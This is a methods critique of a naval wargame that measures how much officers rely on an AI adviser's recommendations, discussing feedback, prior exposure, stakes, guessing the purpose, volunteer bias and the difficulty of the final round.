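Players learn after every round whether the adviser was right, whereas a real commander might not find out for days. With feedback, Jones and colleagues' AI persuaded 67 per cent of people if it had been right four times before, and 21 per cent if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback therefore seems to increase reliance on advisers with a good record and reduce reliance on those with a bad one. The warship's adviser is right in the first four rounds, so the game probably overstates how much people would rely on it if outcomes stayed hidden. Withholding the outcomes from some teams would test this.

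Delayed feedback could also lead people to blame the wrong adviser, as in the naval game that Parakh and Feigh studied. The warship game avoids this problem by having a single adviser, but real commanders may have several.

**Brief exposure to the adviser.** It is unclear whether officers who have used an AI adviser for months would rely on it more or less than players who met it an hour ago. Officers might come to rely more on a dependable system, but those who have watched one fail could be more sceptical than new users. Jones and colleagues found that people trusted the AI from the start, and mostly lost trust when it made mistakes instead of gaining it when it was right. However, one comparison they hadn't planned in advance suggested that four correct answers made an AI more persuasive, raising its success rate from 74 to 90 per cent. Researchers could vary the number of early rounds,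 or have players train with the adviser for several weeks.

Wargame players face no real stakes, so those who don't care about the result may accept advice to save effort, which would overstate reliance. They may also choose at random. If a fifth of teams did so, a 20-point effect would shrink to 16 points. In a real crisis, fear could make people check advice more carefully or make them more willing to accept an answer, so it is unclear whether the lack of stakes raises or lowers reliance overall. Paying players for good decisions would help, but equal rewards for firing correctly and holding fire correctly would imply that a missed attack and a downed airliner are equally bad. The organisers should set different penalties for the two mistakes and explain them to every team.

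**Guessing the purpose.** Players who realise that the game is about trust in AI may look for a trick and reject advice they would normally accept. Others may follow the advice to please the researchers. Suspicion seems more likely, particularly if the consent form mentions deception, but this is a guess. Organisers can make the purpose harder to guess by advertising a game about naval crises and including the AI adviser among several other sources of information. They can then use the question about the study's purpose to find out how many players worked it out.

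People who volunteer for a wargame may be unusually interested in technology, which could mean that they trust AI more or that they know more about its failures. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the tendency to change an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with AI background, so even knowing who volunteered would not show whether they rely on AI more or less than other officers. It would be better to run the game in a course that a whole class of officers takes, while letting anyone keep their data out of the study. A short questionnaire beforehand could measure the officers' experience with AI.

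The difficulty of round five could change the result more than anything else in the design. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants had felt unsure about the final question, and the AI persuaded 84 per cent of them. In the third, participants had felt almost certain about the final question, and the AI persuaded 42 per cent of those who talked with it. The experiments differed in other ways, but confidence also predicted resistance to the AI within each one. A wargame with only one scenario would therefore show high reliance if the radar picture were confusing and low reliance if it were clear, even with the same players and adviser.

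The organisers should write several versions of round five and assign them at random. The evidence should be clearer in some versions than in others, and in some the adviser should wrongly recommend holding fire against a real attacker. With only one version, a large effect might mean either that people trust the AI too much or that they are too ready to believe any warning of an attack.
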